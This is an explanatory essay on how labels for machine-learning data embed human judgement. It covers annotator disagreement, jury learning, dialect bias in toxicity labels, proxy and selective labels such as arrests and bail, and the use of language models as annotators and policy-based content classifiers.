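On irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a program that always gave the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than that program. The systems did much better on the two datasets with only four labellers, each of whom had supplied hundreds of answers to learn from. Those labellers had also written explanations of their answers, which all three leading systems used. The task becomes far easier if a system reads the explanation for the answer it has to predict, but a new text would have no such explanation.

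On the other task, predicting the distribution, Opt-ICL had an average distance of 0.422 from the labellers' answers about irony. The measure adds the errors for "ironic" and "not ironic", which are always equal, so the system's predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most frequent distribution was off by 26. Even a system that predicted the whole population's share exactly would show large errors on this measure, because each exchange had only about five labellers. If 30% of the population would call a reply ironic, the share among five random people differs from 30% by an average of 17 points.

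The three best systems all first predicted each labeller's answers, then derived the distribution from those predictions. In Opt-ICL's tests, including examples of a labeller's earlier answers helped a great deal, while including facts such as age and gender hardly helped, though another team's predictions did improve with nationality and ethnicity. Every labeller in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well any system would predict the answers of a new labeller.

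These methods predict least accurately for the people they most need to represent, those who disagree most with other labellers. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared the errors for different labellers. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the mean squared error, measured as a share of the squared length of the rating scale, which is an increase of 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. Surprisingly, the number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference.

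Some of the people who disagree most may be careless, and nobody can predict random answers. But the algorithms also use information from labellers who seem similar, which helps least with someone who resembles nobody else in the data. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want good performance should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice for prescriptive labels, but for descriptive labels it would improve the score by removing the differences that the dataset was supposed to record.

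### "The system still has to decide"

A forum must either show a comment or hide it, so one might object that recording every labeller's view only postpones a majority vote. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that even models trained on diverse opinions usually have to produce one output, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with the majority label.

Perspectivists can reply that the forum should choose its decision rule openly, after seeing how people differ, rather than leave it to whoever happened to sign up for the labelling work. Jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, shows how this could work. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 labellers, who also gave their gender, race, political affiliation and other details. The model learns to predict how each labeller would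 rate a new comment. Whoever runs the forum then describes a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. It also reports how often other juries of the same description would have decided differently.

The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version given the labellers' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement came from the individual histories, which is a good reason not to treat a group as having a single opinion.

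Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members among the dataset's labellers, and on average they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changed decisions were mostly about divisive comments, on which two random labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This is good evidence that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

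A more diverse jury does not always change the outcome. Suppose a joke targets a group that makes up a quarter of the labellers, and it offends 65% of that group and 5% of everyone else, which is 20% of all labellers. If the forum gives the group half of the seats, 35% of jurors will object on average, and a simple majority vote will still let the joke through. The group would need ten of the twelve seats for the forum to expect more than half of the jurors to object. The forum could instead keep the evenly divided jury and hide any comment to which more than a third of the jurors object. The voting threshold is a separate decision from the makeup of the jury, and a forum that announced only its diverse jury would leave the threshold undisclosed.

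Gordon and colleagues warn that a forum could fill its jury with racists, or blame the jury for the forum's own unpopular policy. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. The jurors are also only predictions, and they don't discuss the case or hear from the comment's author. If dissenters are the hardest people to predict, a jury chosen to include them may represent them less accurately than it appears to.

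A forum with a clear policy may not need a jury. It can collect descriptive labels on a few hundred comments to find out where its members disagree, write a rule based on what it learns, and then have labellers apply that rule to the training data. This follows Röttger and colleagues' advice, because each set of labels has a single purpose. Jury learning is more useful when a forum expects to change its policy, or when different communities share one dataset, since each can choose its own jury without paying for new labels.

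## Whose judgements do labels carry into a model?

A forum that picks a jury has at least decided whose views its classifier should reflect. Most projects never decide this, but their classifiers still reflect somebody's views. These may be the views of the labellers, of whoever worded the labellers' question, or of police officers, judges and managers whose past decisions the model builder reused as labels.

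### Dialect and "offensive" tweets

African American English is a family of dialects common among Black Americans, and some of its ordinary expressions sound rude to other people. Perspective, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in the labels.

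One study used two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations alone don't show that labellers misjudged anything, because the smaller collection was gathered by searching for tweets with terms from a hate speech database, and such a search might pick up different kinds of tweet from different groups.

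The classifiers trained on these labels provide stronger evidence. The researchers counted false alarms, which are tweets that a classifier marked as offensive or abusive but the labellers did not.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: false alarms for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection: false alarms for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
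| Larger collection: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

Both classifiers had learned to treat African American English as a sign of offensiveness, even in tweets that labellers had judged inoffensive. Yet the classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on tweets in the dialect, presumably because labellers had called most of them offensive. A team that compared only accuracy would have thought this classifier served Black authors better.

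The researchers also ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets, with five new crowd workers judging each tweet in each of three conditions. Workers saw only the tweet, saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, or saw the tweet with instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of answers that the tweet could offend somebody fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they read the race instructions. The share of answers that it offended the worker personally fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race instructions but did not change significantly with the dialect alone.

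Some of the original labels therefore depended on what the labellers did not know about the author. The experiment is weaker evidence that the new labels were right, because three-quarters of the workers were White and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from people who speak the dialect would be a better check.

### Labellers' beliefs

A labeller's own opinions can matter too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans answered questionnaires about their beliefs and rated the same 15 posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. These are some of the correlations between participants' characteristics and how racist they rated the five anti-Black posts.

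| Characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The square of the last figure is about 0.33, so scores for racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between participants' average ratings. Participants' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average and White participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

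Black and White participants also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that recruiting more Black labellers may not solve the dialect problem alone.

In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Those with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the association was weaker. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The researchers also compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with the participants' ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for participants who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly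 missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study, so the result only suggests whose judgements Perspective had learned.

### How much does a labeller's background explain?

Newer studies also find differences between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. When the researchers tuned language models on different groups' preferences, the models behaved differently.

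Which group of annotators gives higher ratings can depend on what they are judging. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A project that assumed outsiders always overlook harm would have corrected some labels in the wrong direction.

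Other studies find that background explains little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for posts about American elections and found an association of 0.17 between annotators' political ideology and the label "hate speech", measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Annotators further to the right used the label slightly more often, whereas in the studies by Sap and colleagues conservatives were less inclined to object to anti-Black posts.

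In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language using the labellers' characteristics and more than 300 features of the text. In one dataset, 262 people had given 13,036 ratings of offensiveness to Reddit comments. No characteristic of the labellers, such as age, gender or politics, had a clear effect on its own. Of the seven effects that remained, five were features of the wording, such as the number of hateful words. The other two combined a characteristic of the labeller with a feature of the text. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. The result was similar in a second dataset, about hate speech, where 11 of the 15 remaining effects were features of the wording.

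An earlier analysis of the Reddit ratings found that labellers' characteristics affected their ratings. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their result differs because their model includes a separate level of strictness for each labeller. The average labeller gave about 50 ratings. If one of the few oldest labellers is strict, treating that person's ratings as independent can make one person's habit look like an effect of age. However, their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a characteristic that drops out of the model may still have a modest effect.

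Differences in which posts people rated and what the researchers knew about the raters help reconcile the two sets of results. Sap and colleagues chose posts likely to divide people by their views on race, and measured those views directly. A large dataset contains many posts on which such views make no difference, and a person's age or gender is a poor guide to what they believe. Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which opinions about whether toxic content is a problem greatly helped predict hate-speech labels, while gender and education did not. Maurer and colleagues report that labellers' attitudes played a strong role even across the four datasets, though the patterns varied considerably.

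People who share a background also disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about slurs reclaimed by the groups they once insulted, and starts from the hypothesis that members of one community will often disagree about text containing these slurs. A project labelling such text would therefore need several people from the community, and should ask about their experience and opinions as well as their age and race. A demographic quota can help find people with relevant knowledge, but doesn't guarantee that they have it.

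Small average differences between groups can still matter. If one group is slightly stricter about every post, a large dataset will reproduce that strictness precisely. If the groups differ only on posts in one dialect, the average over all posts will hide the difference.

### Judging features and judging violations

The wording of a question can change the labels even when similar people answer it. Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when they asked only about an item's features than when they asked whether the item broke a rule. One of their rules banned large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking dogs from an apartment building. People who saw this rule judged whether a dog broke it, then marked the features that justified their answer.

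Part of the gap could come from counting a "yes" to any of three feature questions as a violation. If people wrongly say "yes" to each question 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, then a dog with none of the features has a 14% chance of at least one wrong "yes". But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 individual features across the four rules, people who had seen the rule were less likely to say that the feature was present. For example, they were less likely to call the same dog "large" when the rule counted size against it.

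The difference was greatest where the features were debatable. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 63% of the meals on which at least 20% of the feature answers disagreed. The researchers found no sign that the results depended on the order of the questions, or on whether the questions asked about breaking the rule or complying with it. They suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can hurt somebody, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

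Classifiers trained on the feature labels were harsher and also less accurate when the researchers tested them against held-out judgements of violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For online comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model and changing the labels raised it by 5.5%.

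These tests treat people's judgements about the rule as correct. A building manager could object that a large dog breaks the rule whether or not people would enforce it. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method is right, and the answer depends on what the manager wants. The feature labels are wrong if the model is supposed to do what human enforcers would have done. They may be right if the manager wants stricter enforcement, but tenants should hear about the stricter rule before a program applies it.

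The size of the gap is unlikely to hold elsewhere. All the participants were crowd workers in the United States or Canada, the rules were invented, and the researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. An ordinary sample would contain more clear cases, on which the two methods agree. But the gap was in the same direction for all four rules, so anyone who builds a judgement out of factual labels should test it against at least a small set of direct judgements.

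The gap was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a social group is an unlikely cause. Any developers who prefer factual labels because human judgements can be prejudiced would also still rely on a judgement, since somebody has to decide that one "yes" is enough for a violation.

### Arrests, hires and approvals as labels

Institutions record their own decisions, and a model builder can reuse these records as labels without paying labellers. An arrest record shows whom the police arrested, a personnel file shows whom a manager hired, and a bank's files show which loans it approved. A classifier trained to predict "hired" learns to imitate the managers, including any who favoured graduates of their own university.

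Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe evidence that arrests depend on policing as well as on crime. In Seattle, the police concentrated their resources in certain places and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did. Another study estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how fast people drove.

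When arrests are used as a proxy for crime, as health spending was for medical need, giving a model more information can make it worse. Suppose Lee and Max have each been arrested three times. Police make an arrest for one offence in five where Lee lives and one in ten where Max lives. The average person in the data commits ten offences a year, and people with unusual records tend to move half the distance towards that average.

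| | Lee (heavily policed area) | Max (lightly policed area) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 3 | 3 |
| Offences last year, judging by the arrests | 15 | 30 |
| Expected offences next year | 12.5 | 20 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 2 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the two men the same score. If it also uses where they live, it predicts arrests more accurately and gives Lee the higher score, although Max is likely to commit more offences. A test against held-out arrests would favour the model with the extra information.

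Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Roughly, leaving out a piece of information improves predictions of crime if, among people who are alike in the other recorded respects, that information is associated with more arrests but not more crime. If living in a certain area itself made people much more likely to offend, leaving the area out could make the predictions worse. A model builder can't tell from arrest data alone which situation applies. Nobody has a complete record of offences, so the researchers had to simulate them for the 25,918 American felony cases they studied.

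### Selective labels

Some labels are missing because of an earlier decision. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up for court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as selective labels. A bank has the same problem with loans it refused, and an employer with applicants it turned away.

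Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files look identical. In court, the judge learns that 40 of them have a relative who will bring them to the trial, but nobody records this. The judge releases these 40 and detains the other 60.

| | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Outcome recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reliable relative | 40 | 4 | yes |
| Without one | 60 | 30 | no |
| All | 100 | 34 | |

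A model trained on the recorded outcomes predicts that 10% of such defendants (4 in 40) will miss court, but the true figure for the whole group is 34%. If the court released everyone whose predicted risk was below 20%, it would release all 100, and 34 would miss court instead of 4. A held-out test would not detect this error, because it too would include only people whom the judge had released.

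The model's prediction is narrower than the one the court asked for. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model predicts what will happen to people whom a human decision-maker has already selected. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded information causes the same problem with loans, since applicants who accept an offer may know things about their finances that are missing from the bank's data.

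The recorded outcomes do set limits on the true rate. If none of the 60 detained defendants would have missed court, the rate is 4%, and if all of them would have, it is 64%. Outcomes from a more lenient judge can narrow this range. Suppose a second judge, randomly assigned 100 similar defendants, releases 80, of whom 24 miss court. The true rate must then be between 24% and 44%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods that use such differences between judges. These methods depend on courts assigning cases more or less at random, because a judge who received only the easy cases would appear lenient and successful.

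Exact estimates need stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such estimates for cases where the recorded data account for every factor that affected both the decision and the outcome, and where every kind of person had some chance of release. The invented court fails the first condition because nobody recorded the relatives. Another approach is to fill in the missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming that their agreement shows what would have happened. This is reasonable if they agree because they recognise a real danger, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the added labels will reflect that prejudice.

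Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a new system would improve on the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for the comparison come from the old system.

### COMPAS and ORES

COMPAS, a risk score that courts use, has arrest within two years as its label. That label depends partly on where the police patrol, and someone who spends those two years in jail cannot be arrested in the ordinary way. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of arrest would not settle the judge's question, which is how high that chance must be to justify keeping someone in jail.

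Halfaker and Geiger describe an "uneasy comparison" between COMPAS and ORES. Both systems produce scores that people use to decide what or whom to let through. Both are built on the assumption that each decision has a knowable right answer, and such systems often take their answers from past decisions by many people with different assumptions. The comparison is closest for Wikipedia classifiers trained on old reverts, and looser for the ORES damage classifiers, whose labels came from editors answering a question about damage.

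Halfaker and Geiger place more weight on who controls each system.

| | COMPAS | ORES |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to predict | Northpointe, the company that developed it | Engineers together with editors |
| Source of the training data | "Norm groups" from across the United States | Often the wiki that will use the classifier |
| How users get it retrained | By paying the company | By asking the engineers |
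| Who can obtain scores | Clients, through the company's software | Anyone |
| Room for rival classifiers | Little | Several, which may contradict one another |

Publishing COMPAS's code and data would help outsiders find its faults, but a court that disagreed with the choice of label would still need a way to change it. Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that sharing control mainly makes a system easier to examine and criticise, and does not in itself prevent harm. Wikipedia's arrangement would also be hard to copy, because Spanish editors could have PatruBOT blocked when it reverted good edits, but defendants can't switch off a risk score. A court could at least invite defence lawyers to help choose the label and check the errors.

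### When a model influences its successor's labels

When people act on a model's scores, they create records that a model builder may use as labels for the next model. Suppose that 10% of edits on some wiki are damaging, whether or not the editor has an account. An old classifier wrongly rates anonymous edits as more likely to be damaging, so patrollers check 600 of 1,000 anonymous edits but only 200 of 1,000 edits from registered editors. They revert all the damage they see.

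| | Anonymous | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damaging edits | 100 | 100 |
| Edits that patrollers check | 600 | 200 |
| Edits that patrollers revert | 60 | 20 |

A new classifier trained on these reverts will estimate that anonymous edits are three times as likely as registered ones to need reverting. If patrollers divide their next 800 checks in proportion to this estimate, they will again check 600 anonymous edits and 200 registered ones, and the error will persist indefinitely. If they spend all their checks on the group with the higher estimate, they will revert 80 anonymous edits and no registered ones, and the next classifier will have no examples of damage by registered editors. Every revert was correct, so reviewing them would not reveal the error.

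Software already has some influence on Wikipedia's reverts. According to Halfaker and Geiger, patrollers with machine-learning tools respond within five seconds of an edit. A bot's mistakes can also become labels. If a model builder used old reverts from Spanish Wikipedia without removing PatruBOT's, the new model would learn from edits that the bot should have left alone.

Retraining a bail model on new data can remove mistaken leniency while leaving mistaken severity in place. If the model wrongly rates a type of defendant as safe, the court releases them and soon sees them miss their court dates. But if it wrongly rates a type as dangerous and the court detains them all, there are no outcomes to show that the rating was wrong.

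Patrollers can break the cycle by also checking a small random sample of edits, regardless of score, and using only that sample to estimate how common damage is in each group. A court can't release dangerous people at random to improve its data, but it can learn something from the differences between judges. It can also record whether a judge saw the score before deciding, so that a later model builder can separate out the decisions the score may have influenced.

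### "Every useful label contains a judgement"

One can fairly object to any demand for neutral labels, because someone has to decide what counts as offensive, urgent or dangerous, and a label that avoided all such decisions would be useless to the people who need it. But a judgement becomes a problem when it is hidden, when the people who made it are unrepresentative of those it affects, or when someone uses it for a purpose it was not made for.

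Tenants who read that a program detects "violations" can't tell that its labels came from questions about size and grooming. If they knew, they could dispute the method. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that builders of medical datasets state who decided which labels to include, what to call them and how to produce them, and that they point out labels that depend on individual discretion or on a proxy. People can use this information to see what to object to, though disclosing it doesn't fix a bad label.

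Making labellers more representative takes more than matching the pool to the population. Suppose 13% of the pool know a dialect well. The chance that they form a majority on a random panel of three is under 5%, so a majority vote will usually leave the decision to people who don't know the dialect. A project could instead send posts in that dialect to people who understand it. Defendants are the people most affected by a bail score, but they will rarely be among the police officers whose arrests became the labels.

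The same label can suit one purpose and not another. Labels for short skirts and visible logos are fine for searching a clothing catalogue, but using them to enforce a dress code leads to harsher judgements than people would make themselves. Arrest records are a poor measure of who is dangerous, but a police force that wants to know how many cells it will need next year should predict arrests.

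## What changes when language models apply or replace the labels?

If the engineer gives a language model the codebook entry for "urgent" and asks it to label 100,000 support messages, the model can finish in an afternoon. One person would need about five months at 30 seconds a message. The engineer can then train a small classifier on the model's labels, or have the language model judge each new message from the written definition. Developers also train language models on labels, many of which record which of two answers somebody preferred. In all of these cases, models have made applying a definition much less work, but someone still has to choose the definition.

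### Models that follow a codebook

Capable models now apply a codebook about as consistently as careful people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers labelled the texts using the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models disagreed mostly about texts that had divided the researchers. When the team clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

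Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, nobody should assume that the model is wrong. This is reasonable, but two features of the design may have helped the models. The team drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 13 models tested, and the human coders could not discuss difficult cases with each other, which coders in ordinary projects often do. The main findings still held in a further test that used the original codebooks from three studies. But the comparison takes each codebook as given, so it can't show whether the codebook defines the right thing.

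*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, found a similar level of agreement on a harder task. Two people and a model each assigned 88 papers to one of 22 research problems. The two people chose the same problem for 65.9% of the papers. The model matched one of them on 67.0% and the other on 81.8%.

### When good labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and the comparison can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. Suppose two parties' manifestos have the same number of statements, and 30% of the statements in each are about the economy. A hurried person and a model each label 90% of the statements correctly. The person's mistakes are random, but the model's are all in party A's manifesto, where it wrongly marks a fifth of all the statements as economic.

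| | Party A, labelled "economic" | Party B, labelled "economic" | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Hurried person | 34% | 34% | 90% |
| Model | 50% | 30% | 90% |

The person's labels correctly show no difference between the parties. The model's labels show a gap of 20 points that does not exist.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task and producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions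 matched.

A model's labels could show an effect that the human labels did not, miss one that they did, or reverse its direction. The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
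| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even the best model led to the wrong conclusion nearly a third of the time. High accuracy made wrong conclusions less likely but did not reliably prevent them. On one task about essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions for half of the hypotheses.

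A dishonest researcher could report false findings much more often by trying many combinations and picking one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a significant result, and the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. Running any analysis in many ways is likely to produce a false finding, so these figures are mainly a warning to reviewers. The 31% is more relevant to honest researchers, who still have to choose a model and a prompt.

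The 31% figure should also be read with caution. A result counts as a wrong conclusion even if it only moves from just above the usual significance threshold to just below it. Errors were most common near the threshold but still frequent far from it. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as free of error, so we can't tell from their study how often a second team of people would have reached a different conclusion. GPT-4o is much weaker than the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested a year later, which probably make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the models' task was easier than in most real projects.

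### Changing the prompt or the model

Rewording a prompt can change the labels a model assigns, even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. In one test reported in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that this instability is worst in tasks that require interpretation.

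The choice of model can also change a study's results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed a 2021 study with labels from different models, and the estimated effect ranged from 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 with Gemma-3-27B. A reader who saw only one of these estimates would have no reason to suspect that it depended so much on the model.

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. This does not necessarily contradict the findings about wording, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, and it held accuracy constant. If bad phrasing made the labels less accurate, the analysis would attribute the effect to accuracy rather than to prompt style. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in errors, so much of what makes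 a conclusion go wrong is still hard to predict.

People misread instructions too, but several people will usually misread them in different ways, so their disagreement is visible. A model with one prompt can apply the same mistaken reading to all 100,000 messages. The engineer can look for this by running several prompts and models, choosing the main combination in advance and reporting the results of all of them. Some human labels are still worth buying. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone produced false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers simply combined human and model labels. A sample that small will miss many real effects, but *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) shows that statistical corrections can combine the two kinds of label more safely, even when the human labels contain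 errors.

### A written policy as the classifier

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples, without access to the definition used to label them. A sufficiently capable language model can instead be given the definition and apply it to each case, with no training examples for that particular task.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for classifying content, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model receives a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. Because the policy is part of the input, editing it changes the classifier immediately, without retraining. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could write one on fake reviews.

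People's labels still helped to produce this ability. OpenAI first developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool, and trained the tool's model by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The model learned from labels made under some policies and could then apply others.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts. A policy for the support messages might look like this:

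| Part | Invented entry for "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent. If the message lacks the facts needed to decide, answer "review". |
| Definitions | "Harm" means injury or illness, spoiled stock, or lost sales. |
| Criteria | Urgent: harm is likely before the end of the next working day. Not urgent: anything else, even if the customer writes "urgent". |
| Examples | "The vaccine fridge at our clinic failed an hour ago": 1. "URGENT: please change the logo on our invoices": 0. |

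The last part is a set of labelled examples, and the guide suggests four to six from close to the boundary between the categories. It also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested that policies of about 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) work best, although the model can handle much longer ones. All of this would also be good advice for a codebook written for people.

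### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results for three tests. In the first, the model judged each text against several policies at once and got credit for a text only if all its judgements were right. The other two results are F1 scores on public datasets.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
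|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column make the models look less accurate on individual policies than they are. If a test used five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, the model would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, a company that needs every judgement to be right for every post could not rely on such a model alone.

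OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, then applies the reasoning model only to that content. The written reasoning can contain rules that are not in the policy, which limits its value as an explanation.

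More recent evidence supports the first limitation. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a classifier that the company Reflection trained to detect 14 kinds of harm in chatbot conversations. On the company's own benchmark, Iris beat gpt-oss-safeguard by more than 10 points of F1, even though only gpt-oss-safeguard had access to Reflection's policy. When each model could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the next best model caught 66.1%. Reasoning models did badly under this limit because they tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also misses many real violations.

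Reflection built both Iris and the benchmark around its own policy, so the comparison favours Iris. The best general-purpose reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris on public datasets after items whose labels conflicted with the policy were removed, but it used far more computing power.

A panel of language models labelled 60,361 of Iris's training records, and larger models from the same company supplied probabilities for another 106,978, so Iris does not show that people must label the training data. The panel agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 88% of the 2,574 requests and 83% of the 4,274 responses that people checked. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose their thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since the rate of false alarms may differ from the benchmark rate.

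### Negotiating the policy text

When a model applies a written policy, disagreements about the label become disagreements about the policy's wording. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues studied this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Several models then classified the posts, given either short descriptions of the categories alone or those descriptions plus the principles behind them, detailed rules, or both.

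The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the scores are rough. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used the rules of a company that supplies its automated checks. But the benefit of detailed rules is consistent with the earlier experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which people agreed about hate speech only when they had full guidelines.

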